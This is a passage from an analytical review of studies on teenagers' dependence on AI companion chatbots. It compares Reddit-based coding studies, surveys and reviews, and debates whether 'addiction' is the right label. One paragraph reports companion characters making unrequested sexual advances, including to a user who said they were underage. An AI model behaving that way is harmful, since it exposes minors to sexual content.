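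All these limits apply to what the teenagers wrote, and they may have gone through much more than they described. Somebody asking strangers for help describes what hurts most and has no reason to work through a list of symptoms. A teenager who mentions only that they have reinstalled the app five times may well have felt anxious each time they deleted it. The figure of 13 is therefore the maximum number of posts that show the full pattern, not an estimate of how many of the writers were addicted.

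To find that out, researchers would have to ask each person about each component. Lakatos, Koltai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does nose spray addiction exist?*, interviewing 20 adults who overused decongestant nasal sprays. They based their questions on Griffiths's model and published a table of the components each person described. All 20 described salience and tolerance, 19 withdrawal and 17 mood modification. Because the table is arranged by person, readers can check how many participants could have met all six criteria, which they can't do for the Drexel posts. Four participants lacked either withdrawal or mood modification, so no more than 16 can have met all six.

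The nasal spray study also suggests how much asking matters. Mood modification came up with 17 of 20 people when an interviewer raised the subject, and in 13 of the Drexel study's 318 posts, where nobody did. The comparison is loose, because the interviewees were adults whom a specialist had already diagnosed as dependent on the spray, and people tend to talk about feelings when asked about them. Still, a gap that wide is a good reason not to take the low count in the posts as a sign that few of the teenagers used chatbots to change their mood.

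### How well the codes fit the components

The counts also depend on which codes the researchers placed under which component, and some of those placements are doubtful.

For Griffiths, withdrawal depends on being unable to engage in the activity, but 22 of the 33 withdrawal codings in the Drexel study are for teenagers who were upset or frustrated with updates. A user who is annoyed that a new filter has made a character dull can still chat for as long as they like, so this is dissatisfaction with a product. A user whose favorite character has vanished, however, can no longer reach what they were attached to. Most of the excerpts in the preprint are of this second kind. One teenager asked whether it was healthy to cry because a favorite bot was down, having built "a whole life story" with him.

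The Drexel group's later study includes reactions even closer to Griffiths's definition. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one user who had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable, and another who considered a character dead after a model update changed its personality. Panic during an outage is easy to recognize as withdrawal. The second reaction looks more like grief, since the user could still talk to the altered character but no longer wanted to. In that study, the researchers classified distress at losing access and complaints about updates as separate topics under different themes. The earlier codebook has a single code for both, so readers can't tell how many of the 22 posts were about loss and how many were about a worse product.

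The researchers also interpreted irritation with the platform in two opposite ways. They counted teenagers' being upset about new restrictions as a symptom of withdrawal, but counted leaving because of such restrictions as a way of disengaging.

At the same time, the withdrawal count may be too low. One teenager in the preprint felt "really anxious" whenever they were offline and missing their bot, and then felt bad while chatting because the character was fake. That is withdrawal in the ordinary sense, but the three withdrawal codes cover only updates, similar sites and thoughts about the app after quitting. The writer who expected to go crazy without the app and the one who felt empty when trying to quit appear in the discussions of conflict and salience.

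Tolerance has a similar weakness. It implies that the same amount of use has less effect over time, but "Started out innocent", which supplies 13 of the 18 codings, covers any use that began casually and became serious. Every habit begins with less use than it later involves, and use can rise for other reasons. The teenager who went from occasional to daily use as depression set in may have had more distress to soothe, while each chat helped as much as before. None of the preprint's excerpts on tolerance describes getting less out of the same amount of chatting. The 89 hours show only that use was very high in one week, not that it had grown. However, Griffiths also explains tolerance as a gradual increase in the time a person spends on the activity each day, and most of these posts would meet that looser standard.

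By contrast, the coding undercounts mood modification. Griffiths writes that mood modification "can be seen as a coping strategy". The Drexel codebook has a "Coping Mechanism" code for teenagers who turn to Character.AI to manage stress and emotional distress or to escape from real life, but it belongs to the question about reasons for use. The mood modification code is defined in almost the same way, as using Character.AI to manage stress, sadness or anxiety. If the researchers had also counted the 39 coping posts as mood modification, it would have gone from the rarest component to the third most common, with between 39 and 52 posts, depending on how many already had both codes.

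The line between conflict and salience, the two largest components, is also uncertain. Griffiths counts putting the activity first as salience and damage to social life as conflict. The Drexel team did nearly the reverse, placing "Prioritizes CharAI over everything else" under conflict and "Losing relationships and furthering isolation" under salience. Swapping the two would give salience 160 codings and conflict 155, making salience the most frequent component instead of conflict. The team's choice is defensible, because its definition of prioritizing Character.AI includes neglected responsibilities, which do belong under conflict. But the finding that conflict was the most frequent component depends on decisions of this kind. The 15 posts coded as relapse do match Griffiths's definition, because they describe quitting for a while and going back, often to the same level of use or a higher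 one.

Different coding decisions would also change the maximum number of posts that could show all six components. Adding the coping posts to mood modification would make relapse the component with the fewest posts and raise the maximum from 13 to 15. Limiting withdrawal to the thoughts and guilt that teenagers reported after quitting would lower the maximum to five.

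## Other studies of what users write online

The Drexel counts depend heavily on the codebook, so another team's study of similar material is a useful comparison. At the same conference in April 2026, Shen and colleagues, led from the University of British Columbia, presented a study of 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. The writers could be any age, and they used ChatGPT and other products as well as Character.AI.

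### Roleplay, companionship and endless questions

The British Columbia team searched the web for Reddit discussions of chatbot addiction and chose 14 forums, some about AI, some about addiction and some for general advice. In each forum, software ranked the posts by how close they were in meaning to a phrase such as "addiction", and the lead researcher screened the top 100. This method can find a post about staying on the app until dawn even if it contains no search terms. The team also collected up to three popular comments under each relevant post, so an "entry" can be a post or a comment.

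Three people coded the entries and tested their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They scored 0.69 on 85 entries. They disagreed mostly about people who discussed chatbot addiction without saying they had it, so the team limited the study to first-hand reports and scored 0.78 on 78 new entries. The coders then divided the remaining 581 among themselves. Most entries therefore had a single coder, as in the Drexel study, but here the coders had first checked their agreement. They report one score for all the coding, which doesn't show how well they agreed on any particular symptom.

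The coders assigned 224 of the 334 entries to one of three types. The largest, with 125 entries, was escapist roleplay, in which users become absorbed in stories they invent with the chatbot, often about a celebrity or a television character. In 22 of these entries, the writers mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life. One writer had long daydreamed about a public figure, and did so far more intensely after finding a bot modeled on that person.

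In the 86 entries of the pseudosocial companion type, users treat the chatbot as a friend, relative or partner. Loneliness came up in 23 of them. The epistemic rabbit hole type has only 13 entries, from people who cannot stop asking questions and tell themselves they are being productive. One described brain fog, and another found the idea of going back to Google unsettling.

Some entries fitted both roleplay and companionship, and the coders chose a main type by discussion. Even so, the size of the roleplay group suggests a gap in the April study. Most of that study's salience codes concern attachment to a character or the loss of people, but someone can spend whole days on a roleplay story without being attached to any of its characters.

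Shen and colleagues explain all three types by what they call the "AI Genie", meaning that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. By typing a request, users can choose from a practically unlimited supply of characters, topics and plots, and adjust each to their taste. This describes the appeal well, but it explains less well who develops a problem, because people who close the app after ten minutes can get the same things, and the study includes no such people for comparison.

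### Symptoms and ways of stopping

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The percentages below are shares of those 197, or of the 83 roleplay and 58 companion entries among them.

| Symptom | Entries | All | Roleplay | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55.3% | 66.3% | 46.6% |
| Conflict | 63 | 32.0% | 33.7% | 32.8% |
| Trouble managing emotions | 47 | 23.9% | 16.9% | 36.2% |
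| Relapse | 45 | 22.8% | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19.3% | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14.2% | 13.3% | 19.0% |
| Cognitive change | 24 | 12.2% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Personality change | 6 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Dreams of relapsing | 2 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The symptom percentages are based only on the 197 entries in which the coders found a symptom, which makes the symptoms look more common than they were. Salience appeared in 55 percent of those entries but in 33 percent of all 334. The other 137 entries also described addictive use but mentioned nothing the coders counted as a symptom.

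Trouble managing emotions was about twice as common in the companion entries as in the roleplay entries. One writer remembered crying over the time they had spent on something imaginary, going back because it felt good, and ending up lonely again. Relapse was equally common in both types of entry.

In 79 entries, writers said whether something they had tried helped. The most common approach was to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app. This helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Substitutes helped more often, particularly for people in the roleplay type. Writers found hobbies and other outlets, such as writing, drawing, gaming or roleplaying without AI, helpful in 18 of 19 entries. One writer advised matching the hobby to the character, so that someone who had been chatting with chef characters would try new recipes. Making real connections helped all four people in the companion type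 who reported trying it, but none of the three in the roleplay type.

The split could be due to chance, though it makes sense that a lonely person needs company and a storyteller needs somewhere to put the stories. If company worked equally well for both types, a split this clean among seven people would still arise about one time in 35, and the researchers compared several strategies, which makes a chance result more likely. People who have found something that works may also be keener to recommend it. UBC was less cautious in its announcement, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which reported that for people attached to a chatbot, real-world relationships "helped reduce dependence the most", a finding that rests on four entries.

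### The Drexel group's larger collection

The Drexel group later searched Reddit much more widely for a September 2026 preprint, in which Namvarpour and colleagues collected 895,600 posts from 260 forums about AI. A keyword filter, which gave extra weight to combinations such as attachment with distress, reduced these to 9,884 posts. GPT-4o mini classified 6,511 of them as probably written by teenagers, and 5,608 remained after the team removed duplicates, very short posts and posts that had been deleted.

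The same model then picked out passages that each expressed a distinct idea or experience. Because language models sometimes alter or invent quotations, the researchers kept a passage only if it appeared word for word in the original post. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Topic-modeling software grouped the quotations by meaning into 62 clusters, leaving out the 38 percent that fitted none. Two of the researchers read the clusters together, merged or dropped some, and arrived at 53 topics in seven broader themes. They did not code separately, so they have no agreement score. The table shortens the theme names, and a post can count toward several themes.

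| Theme | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, social and academic costs | 1,730 | Kept choosing the chatbot with exams close |
| Support that is always available | 1,553 | Could get comfort without waiting for an appointment |
| Effects on relationships, wellbeing and sense of reality | 844 | Gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people |
| Gendered and sexual behavior by characters | 801 | Set up a parent figure that kept turning sexual |
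| Roleplay, memory and identity | 664 | Came to resemble their own characters uncomfortably closely |
| Dependence on the company's decisions | 584 | Renewed a subscription because losing access felt unbearable |
| Adolescent vulnerability and age limits | 401 | Lost a way of coping because they were a minor |

The age screen appears strong in the group's test on 1,000 posts. Its precision (the share of accepted posts that were right) was 0.954, and its recall (the share of teenage posts it found) was 0.740. These figures and the reported accuracy of 0.908 imply that about 311 of the test posts were teenage and that the model accepted about 241 posts, 11 of them wrongly.

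However, the model accepted 24 percent of the posts in the test and 66 percent of the candidates in the main run. If its error rates were the same in both, teenagers must have written nearly nine in ten of the candidate posts. That is unlikely, because the collection draws on forums for ChatGPT and for Replika, an app officially for adults. In the April study, the same model accepted only 9 percent of posts from the Character.AI forum. More probably, the test posts differed from the candidates, or the model was less strict in the main run. In either case, the precision of 0.954 may not apply to the final collection. The researchers call the posts "teen relevant" and do not claim to know who wrote them.

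In their limitations section, they add that Reddit users are not representative, that the accounts may be selective or incomplete, and that their topics describe the collected accounts without estimating how common anything is. The instructions for extracting quotations also prioritized dependence, difficulty stopping, distress and loneliness, so the table cannot show whether companions do teenagers more harm or more good.

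### What users valued

Despite that selection, the collection contains detailed accounts of benefits. Some users could say things to a chatbot because nobody was there to judge them. One tried out different pronouns in a chat, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and realized that their assigned gender did not fit. Another practiced romantic conversations and then had the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. Others used stories to approach painful experiences indirectly. One of them found it easier to describe panic in a scene than to explain it to someone.

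The April study has far less of this, partly because its codes for support and creativity cover only teenagers' reasons for using the app. The later accounts describe results outside the app, such as a conversation with a crush, but these results are self-reported.

Users' posts also complicate the idea of the AI Genie, because many users did not get what they asked for. Characters forgot facts that users kept repeating, made unrequested advances, and in one account continued using sexual language after the user had said they were underage. Easy wish fulfillment alone doesn't explain why these users stayed attached to a product that often disappointed them.

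### Perceived reciprocity

Namvarpour and colleagues offer a different explanation, the user's sense that the chatbot is taking part in the relationship too. They call this perceived reciprocity and divide it into three parts.

- Contingent communication: the chatbot answers what this user has just written, so the exchange has a responsive present.
- Relational continuity: earlier conversations seem to carry over into later ones, so the relationship has a shared past.
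- Perceived subjectivity: a stable name, voice and personality, along with expressions of feeling, give the impression of somebody on the other side.

A character in a novel may have a rich personality but can't answer a reader's letter. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could answer but did not normally build a lasting history with anyone. A modern companion chatbot can have a rich personality, answer its users and build a lasting history with them, which explains much of what the idea of a parasocial relationship leaves unexplained.

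A user can feel guilty about hurting a chatbot without believing that it is conscious. One student felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if it were a betrayal, because the chatbot's character acted sad about it. The student already knew that the chatbot was not real, so they would have learned nothing from a reminder that it was only software.

The three parts also help explain why users might panic during an outage but grieve after a model update. An outage stops contingent communication, while an update can damage continuity and the impression of a particular someone. A company would need different measures to prevent each loss.

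The researchers developed this account from the posts, so the same posts cannot be used to test it. They present it as a way of looking at these relationships and do not claim that reciprocity alone causes dependence. Their proposed tests include repeatedly surveying teenagers with verified ages to see whether a stronger sense of reciprocity comes before dependence, and comparing companions whose memory the user controls with those whose memory the platform controls.

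### How other users replied

Teenagers who post about overreliance usually post where other users of the same product can see it. In *You Need to Drop the App*, Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues (2026) examined 973 comment trees (a comment and its replies) under 144 posts by self-identified teenagers. Most responses offered information or emotional support, though some were dismissive or mocking.

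Teenagers who posted about withdrawal or excessive use tended to get advice and practical strategies, while those who posted about relapse more often got reassurance and encouragement. This division is sensible, since someone who has relapsed has probably already heard the advice to delete the app. The comments do not show whether either kind of reply helped.

A companion paper, *Who is Responsible for Teens' AI Companion Overreliance?* (Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues, 2026), looked at whom the commenters blamed. Those who discussed responsibility openly often named parents and platform companies, not the teenagers. They regarded parents as gatekeepers and criticized companies for design choices that could put minors at risk. They disagreed about restrictions, which some thought would deprive teenagers of their autonomy and the benefits they got from chatbots. Most of these opinions came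 from people who chose to spend time on a Character.AI forum, yet they did not simply defend the product.

The replies may also affect what researchers later find. A newcomer who reads threads about relapse learns to describe reinstalling an app as a relapse. One writer in the British Columbia study dreamed of having broken a "streak" of days without chatbots, a word familiar from recovery groups. Such language may fit the experience well, but some of the resemblance to addiction could come from wording that users picked up on the forum.

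### Where the studies disagree

The British Columbia and Drexel researchers ranked the six components differently, and a third team, at Nokia Bell Labs, found yet another order. For *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 248,830 posts from seven forums about AI companions. A language model extracted 8,207 exchanges between users and chatbots from those posts and labeled each for signs of addiction. Its labels matched human judgments 80 percent of the time in a small test.

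| | Drexel, April | British Columbia | Nokia Bell Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team labeled | 318 posts | 197 entries with symptoms | 8,207 exchanges |
| Most common component | Conflict | Salience | Mood modification |
| Second | Salience | Conflict | Salience |
| Tolerance | 18 codings | No row | Relabeled as attachment |

Much of the disagreement between the first two studies comes from how they define conflict. Shen and colleagues define it as interference with other tasks and normal functioning. The Drexel team also counted teenagers' frustration, worry and shame about their own use, which make up 105 of its 171 conflict codings. Without those, conflict falls to 66 and salience, with 144, ranks first, as it does in the British Columbia study.

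Mood modification ranks first in the Nokia study partly because the researchers labeled chatbot exchanges, mostly from people who were not asking for help. In one example, a user sends an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ends up blushing and distracted at work. The researchers count this as both mood modification and salience, a standard that a text from a human boyfriend would often meet too.

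The absence of a row for tolerance also depends on how tolerance is defined. Shen and colleagues report that they did not see tolerance in the traditional sense, in which people need more and more time for the same effect. Some users mentioned spending more time, but more often users broadened their use by opening several chats at once or bringing the chatbot new kinds of problems. They suggest that this broadening may itself be a form of tolerance, and cite earlier work in which gamers described wanting new rewards instead of longer sessions.

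One account in the appendix of the British Columbia study comes from a writer whose use began "very innocently" and grew until they were up all night before work. The Drexel study would count this as tolerance, because its codebook places a code called "Started out innocent" under that component. The British Columbia study does not code for tolerance, so none of its entries can show all six components, although one writer reported the other five.

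The two studies also differ on relapse, which the British Columbia study found in 45 entries and the Drexel study in 15 posts. The British Columbia definition is again broader, covering any inability to cut down voluntarily, while the Drexel code covers only users who quit and went back. Some of the 36 Drexel posts in which users ask how to quit might have counted as relapse under the British Columbia definition. The British Columbia team also searched addiction forums, where people go to discuss failed attempts to stop.

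### Why agreement on Reddit is not independent confirmation

Although their rankings differ, the researchers describe much the same experiences. People turn to a chatbot for comfort or fantasy, some neglect sleep, hobbies and friends, and some delete the app and come back. The British Columbia study is particularly useful because its three coders checked how well they agreed with each other, which makes it unlikely that the main Drexel themes reflect only one reader's interpretation.

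Agreement among these studies does little to show that the posts give a fair picture of users. Repeating the work corrects individual coders' mistakes but not a bias in who posts. Every team that searches Reddit for "addiction" or "dependence" will find mostly unhappy users, so new studies will agree with earlier ones.

The studies also share material. The forum r/CharacterAI, the only source for the April study, supplied 2,254 of the 3,930 posts in the September preprint, or 57 percent. Only 59 of the 260 forums in that search contributed a quotation. The April and British Columbia searches cover almost the same period, from around the start of 2023 to April 2025, and use some of the same search terms. Neither team reports how many posts appear in both collections.

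The Drexel preprint and the study by Agarwal and colleagues may quote the same person. Agarwal and colleagues open with a user who is "really anxious every time I'm not online" and misses an AI boyfriend, but feels bad while chatting because he is fake. They attribute the post to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. The Drexel preprint has an almost identical excerpt from r/CharacterAI. One person may have posted in both places, or two people may have described the same feeling in nearly the same words. If it was one person, a reader of both papers could easily count them as two.

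All three teams used Griffiths's model, and both the British Columbia and the Nokia researchers cite the Drexel work, so the teams did not develop their ideas separately. Researchers who look for the same six components will tend to describe their findings in the same terms.

*What Parents Can See*, by researchers at Boston Children's Hospital and their colleagues, is more informative because it uses general forums for teenagers and parents, where casual users and skeptics also write. The researchers found 1,489 relevant posts in the teenagers' forums. Attachment and dependence was the most common risk, raised in 19 percent of those posts, and one user described a session of about forty hours without sleep or food. Emotional support was the most common benefit, at 27 percent. The worry about dependence therefore isn't confined to Character.AI's own forum, but most of the posts raised no risk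 at all. The percentages still describe posts, not teenagers, and some of the writers were discussing other people's use.

Users' conversations with chatbots provide a check that does not depend on what people choose to post. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgment, in 72 conversations (63.2 percent), and evidence of harm, assessed separately, in 12 (10.5 percent). The signs of overreliance appeared in only about a tenth of the users' messages.

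That gap suggests that a sign of reliance is not always a sign of harm. But a transcript contains only the harm that a user mentions to the chatbot or that happens in the chat, so a lost friendship may not appear in it. Many of the records were also short. For half of the 63 participants whose files had usable dates, the history covered about two and a half hours or less. The researchers left out 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of story-based roleplay, because a character's words may not express the user's feelings. Their figures are therefore of little use for judging escapist roleplay, the largest type in the British Columbia study.

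## Whether "addiction" is the right word

Namvarpour and colleagues call the teenagers' problem overreliance and say they avoided "diagnostic or surveillance-like framings" when interpreting the posts. Much of the publicity used stronger language. Drexel University's announcement of the study referred to "addiction-like behavior and struggles to quit". A later Drexel notice, *Teens Alarmed at What AI Is Doing to Their Minds* (2026), pointed readers to stories in Brighter Side and Futurism and described teenagers as "reporting feelings of addiction". That description is accurate, since many of the teenagers used the word about themselves.

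Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reprints the press release under a list of summary points. One of them calls the technology "uniquely addictive" compared with earlier generations because it can remember past conversations and interact through voice or images. In the release, the researchers name the same features but say only that they make overreliance harder to separate from "authentic-feeling relationships". They studied one chatbot platform and no games or social media, so they could not have found that chatbots are more addictive than either.

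AI Directory, a site that lists AI tools, included more of the study's limits. Its summary gives the number of posts and says they came from teenagers who said they felt dependent on Character.AI, so readers can tell that the researchers looked for people with a problem. But it also reports that the teenagers needed more time with the chatbot to feel the same comfort, a finding based on at most 18 of the 318 posts.

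Reporters who write "addiction" are mostly reversing a change of vocabulary made in the conference paper. In the introduction, Namvarpour and colleagues mention "patterns of digital addiction (referred to in this paper as overreliance)", so overreliance is a gentler name for the same thing. They then look for the six components of addiction in the posts.

The choice of word may still affect the people it describes. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports an experiment in which 824 adults evaluated their own Instagram use. When the researchers suggested that frequent use might be an addiction, most participants readily agreed, and many were willing to call themselves addicted even without real symptoms. The Drexel team searched for addict\*, so some posts may have entered the study only because their writers had picked up the label from other users. However, the experiment involved adults and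 a different product, and it tested what people call themselves rather than whether they can stop.

### Too little evidence of harm

In *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". According to Shen and colleagues, who disagree with them, the three reviewed earlier work and found too little evidence that users suffered negative consequences or functional impairment (no longer being able to manage ordinary life at home, school or work).

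The Romanian newspaper Bursa overstated the argument in its headline, *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025). Weak evidence for a disorder is a good reason not to diagnose it, but better studies might still find one. The criticism also concerned ChatGPT, which most people use for tasks, and it came out before the two Reddit studies appeared at CHI. Those studies contain unverified reports of skipped classes and lost friends, which suggest that the harm isn't purely hypothetical.

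The critics have a stronger argument about the questionnaires that researchers use to measure chatbot addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes researchers either adapting scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction or writing their own. Some of the new scales measure craving, withdrawal and tolerance in ways that may not distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence. A student who cannot finish an essay without ChatGPT could get a similar score to one who cannot sleep without saying goodnight to a character.

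Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe that found addictive patterns of AI use in 32.7 percent of them. One sign was compulsive checking, with an average of 18.3 AI interactions a day, but a student could easily reach that number in one evening of homework. It is more worrying that 65.8 percent of the students reported failed attempts to cut down.

### Enthusiasm and the components model

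A broader criticism is that ordinary enthusiasm can meet the criteria of the components model. A sixteen-year-old preparing for a conservatory audition on the cello might think about the piece during class (salience), play to calm herself (mood modification), need longer sessions than before to feel satisfied (tolerance), and be irritable on a family holiday without the instrument (withdrawal). Her parents might complain that she never sees her friends (conflict). After a terrible lesson she might swear to give up music, then start practicing again by the weekend (relapse). She would have all six components, yet few people would call her an addict.

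Griffiths set out the model in 2005. His rule that all six components must be present excludes many enthusiasts, because most of them don't want to stop and so have nothing to relapse from. It doesn't exclude the cellist, and it doesn't keep researchers from mistaking enthusiasm for addiction when they count components one at a time across a collection of posts, as the Drexel team did. Namvarpour and colleagues note that other scholars warn against calling frequent use an addiction, because the existing scales draw on models of substance abuse and because high engagement is harmful only if it causes distress or impairment.

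One remedy is to require serious, persistent harm. In the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, the harm must normally last at least 12 months. Vasiliu similarly reserves "addiction" for a severe and persistent pattern that includes loss of control and continued use despite negative consequences.

The Drexel study did not apply this test, but its codebook gives a rough idea of how the posts would fare. The table sorts the 394 codings for addiction by what each code's definition describes.

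| What the definition describes | Codes | Codings |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected duties, hobbies or people | Puts Character.AI first; withdrawal from hobbies; losing relationships | 80 |
| Trouble stopping | Frustrated about own use; describing relapse | 75 |
| Attachment, worry, shame, mood and other matters | The remaining 13 codes | 239 |

By this count, 39 percent of the codings concern either damage to the teenager's life or trouble stopping. At most 75 posts, or 24 percent, could show both, because a post would need a code from each of the first two rows. The real number may be much lower, because the frustration code covers teenagers who "often", but not always, said they were unable to stop. But 75 is still far more than the 13 posts that could show all six components. Under a test based on harm and control, a cellist who is happy with her choices would not count as addicted, but a teenager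 who skips classes for a chatbot, cannot quit, and never mentions tolerance could.

Persistence is harder to judge, because few teenagers say in the published excerpts how long the problem had lasted. One had thought of a character as a girlfriend for months, and another had spent a summer talking to AI. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and the collected posts start in January 2023, so nobody who posted before September 2023 could have been using it for a full year.

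### What earlier studies had measured

In 2026 Onour Impram of Marmara University in Istanbul, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues published a critical review of this research in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Impram, a clinical psychologist, as wanting to examine "what researchers had actually measured" before drawing conclusions from terms such as attachment and addiction.

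The team considered work from 2010 to 2025 and selected 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two still preprints. They used seven reviews and essays only as background. The 12 studies covered both physical robots and software, which the team separated because sharing a room with a machine differs from typing to one. They also distinguished chatbots that follow a script from those that generate their own replies.

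They also separated several kinds of involvement that other researchers often run together:

- Companionship is friendly company.
- Attachment is a lasting bond in which a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress (a "safe haven"), draws on them for the confidence to explore the world (a "secure base"), and is upset by separation.
- Emotional dependence is reliance on the chatbot for reassurance or for managing one's mood, which is not automatically a disorder.
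- Problematic use involves losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm.

Impram and Szabo's team concluded that the 12 studies do not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. They found a wide range of involvement rather than a single path from warm feelings to a disorder. In one of the studies, for example, 90 percent of surveyed students who used the companion app Replika reported loneliness, and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot, but neither figure measures whether they could stop using it.

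Other researchers treat attachment as part of addiction. One paper included in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* defines generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems combined with difficulty stopping. Vasiliu arranges the terms in a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top. He describes dependence as a perceived need for the chatbot that doesn't necessarily involve loss of control or clear impairment. His pyramid therefore places a teenager who relies on a chatbot but still does well at school above one whose chatbot use has damaged his schoolwork. Impram and Szabo's categories avoid this problem because they don't have to be ranked by severity.

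Their definition of attachment also helps interpret the Drexel posts, 43 of which received the code "Feeling attached to bots". The published excerpts contain good examples of three of the four functions. Teenagers long to talk to a character, seek comfort from one when they are low, and feel anxious when they are offline. The fourth function, the secure base, is much harder to find because most of these teenagers describe retreating from the world. The closest example is the user in the Drexel group's later collection who practiced with a chatbot before speaking to a crush.

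A serious weakness of the review is that the detailed logs of its original database search did not survive, so nobody can check which studies the team found and rejected at that stage. In a second phase, the team checked every included source against published records. They removed a dissertation and a healthcare survey that had no data on participants' relationships with the technology, and added a study they had missed, which combined app reviews with a survey of 66 users. This check guards against misdescribing the included studies, but the team still can't tell from it how many others they missed. The researchers acknowledge that the set is not exhaustive. Their distinctions do not depend on the search, but their conclusion that the evidence falls short applies only to the 12 studies they chose. Those do not include the CHI papers on Reddit posts, which appeared after the cutoff.

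### Why some researchers keep the word

Shen and colleagues accept that researchers should not treat everyday behavior as an illness, but argue that "letting real problems go undiagnosed" also harms users. They present their study of Reddit entries as evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon.

The best evidence for their position is the repeated failure to quit. A fifteen-year-old in the Drexel collection wrote that they should be living their life instead of constantly being on the app, and that they often reinstalled it soon after trying to stop. The teenager who skipped classes for Character.AI was also asking how to stop. If their accounts are accurate, both had lost some control over a habit they wanted to give up, so enthusiasm doesn't explain their behavior.

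"Addiction" could also be the right word for a small group of users even if most people use chatbots without trouble. The Psychiatric Times commentary that compares chatbots to drugs points out that many people use drugs recreationally without becoming addicted, while the same drugs destroy other people's lives.

The argument about undiagnosed problems is less convincing as a defense of the word itself. If a pupil stays up until four every night talking to a character, a school counselor can help without first deciding whether it is an addiction. Vasiliu similarly urges clinicians to watch for impairment, distress and loss of control even without an established diagnosis. An official diagnosis might make treatment easier to get or study, which would be a reason to find out whether the disorder exists but wouldn't show that it does.

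When choosing forums, Shen and colleagues counted a search result as relevant only if it discussed chatbot use in ways consistent with definitions of behavioral addiction, for which they cited Griffiths. They then compared what people had written with Griffiths's components of addiction. Choosing forums this way made a good match more likely, so the match is weak evidence that addiction describes these users better than some other explanation would.

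### Four explanations of one post

One teenager in the Drexel study described deleting the app countless times and always reinstalling it when feeling low. Namvarpour and colleagues present this post as an example of relapse, and it is among the strongest evidence for addiction in the collection. If this is addiction, the teenager cannot control the habit, and part of the low mood may be withdrawal that starts after each deletion and lifts when they reinstall the app.

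The same post can also describe compensation, in which a person uses an activity to make up for something missing elsewhere. The teenager may feel low after arguments at home, have nobody to talk to, and reinstall the app because it is the only comfort available. In that case, they would reinstall it even if they had never been hooked on it. Namvarpour and colleagues come close to this view when they comment on the post that "quitting collapses whenever mood worsens" because the app has become a coping tool.

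An attachment explanation focuses on whom the teenager returns to. A teenager with a strong bond to one character might turn to it when upset, much as a younger child runs to a parent. Research on attachment style supports some connection between attachment and problematic chatbot use. Dolan describes a study in which people who worried more about rejection in their human relationships reported more problematic use, particularly if they tended to see the AI as humanlike.

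Finally, some of the teenager's sadness after deleting the app may be grief for a character who was part of their daily life. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support service may be an expected response. Vasiliu describes Replika users who reacted with grief, anger and distress when the company removed erotic roleplay. He compares their reactions to withdrawal, but they would fit mourning just as well. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companions change or disappear, finds that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder.

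The post is too short to decide among these explanations, but a few more facts about the teenager would help.

| Explanation | Why the teenager reinstalls the app | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | To satisfy an urge or relieve withdrawal | Low moods start soon after each deletion; the urge also comes on good days |
| Compensation | To get comfort that is missing elsewhere | Low moods follow quarrels or lonely weekends; the habit fades once other support appears |
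| Attachment | To be near a particular character when upset | Other characters and other apps give little comfort |
| Grief | To recover a character they miss | The sadness is about that character and eases if the teenager stays away |

The timing of the low moods would be the most useful fact. If the teenager recorded their mood every evening for some weeks before and after deleting the app, a researcher could see whether bad days became more frequent afterward. The researcher would also need to ask how the teenager responds to other characters. One teenager in the study had tried similar apps but still missed the character they had left, which suggests attachment or grief more than a general need to chat. Sadness that eases with time would not by itself distinguish grief from withdrawal, since withdrawal also passes.

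More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Loneliness may bring a teenager to the app, a bond with a character may keep them there, and by the time they find friends the habit may be hard to break. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026), a survey of 277 active users of AI companions, combines compensation with attachment by treating intimacy as a way of coping with loneliness that varies with attachment style and age. The 18 teenagers in the Drexel study who lost interest in the app after gaining new social contact fit compensation best, while those who kept going back against their own wishes are stronger evidence for addiction.

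The explanation also affects what kind of help makes sense. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed that he would replace the lovers with two characters resembling caring sisters and leave out any romance. His condition gradually improved over the next ten days, while he was still using the chatbot. If the psychiatrist had treated this as an addiction, the obvious advice would have been to stop. However, this is only one patient, and the follow-up was very short.

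## Surveys of how many teenagers use companions and how many struggle

Reddit posts and case reports can show what dependence on a chatbot is like, but to learn how common it is, researchers have to survey teenagers who did not come forward on their own. Several organizations have done this since 2025, though most measured only how many teenagers use AI, which is easier than measuring how many struggle with it.

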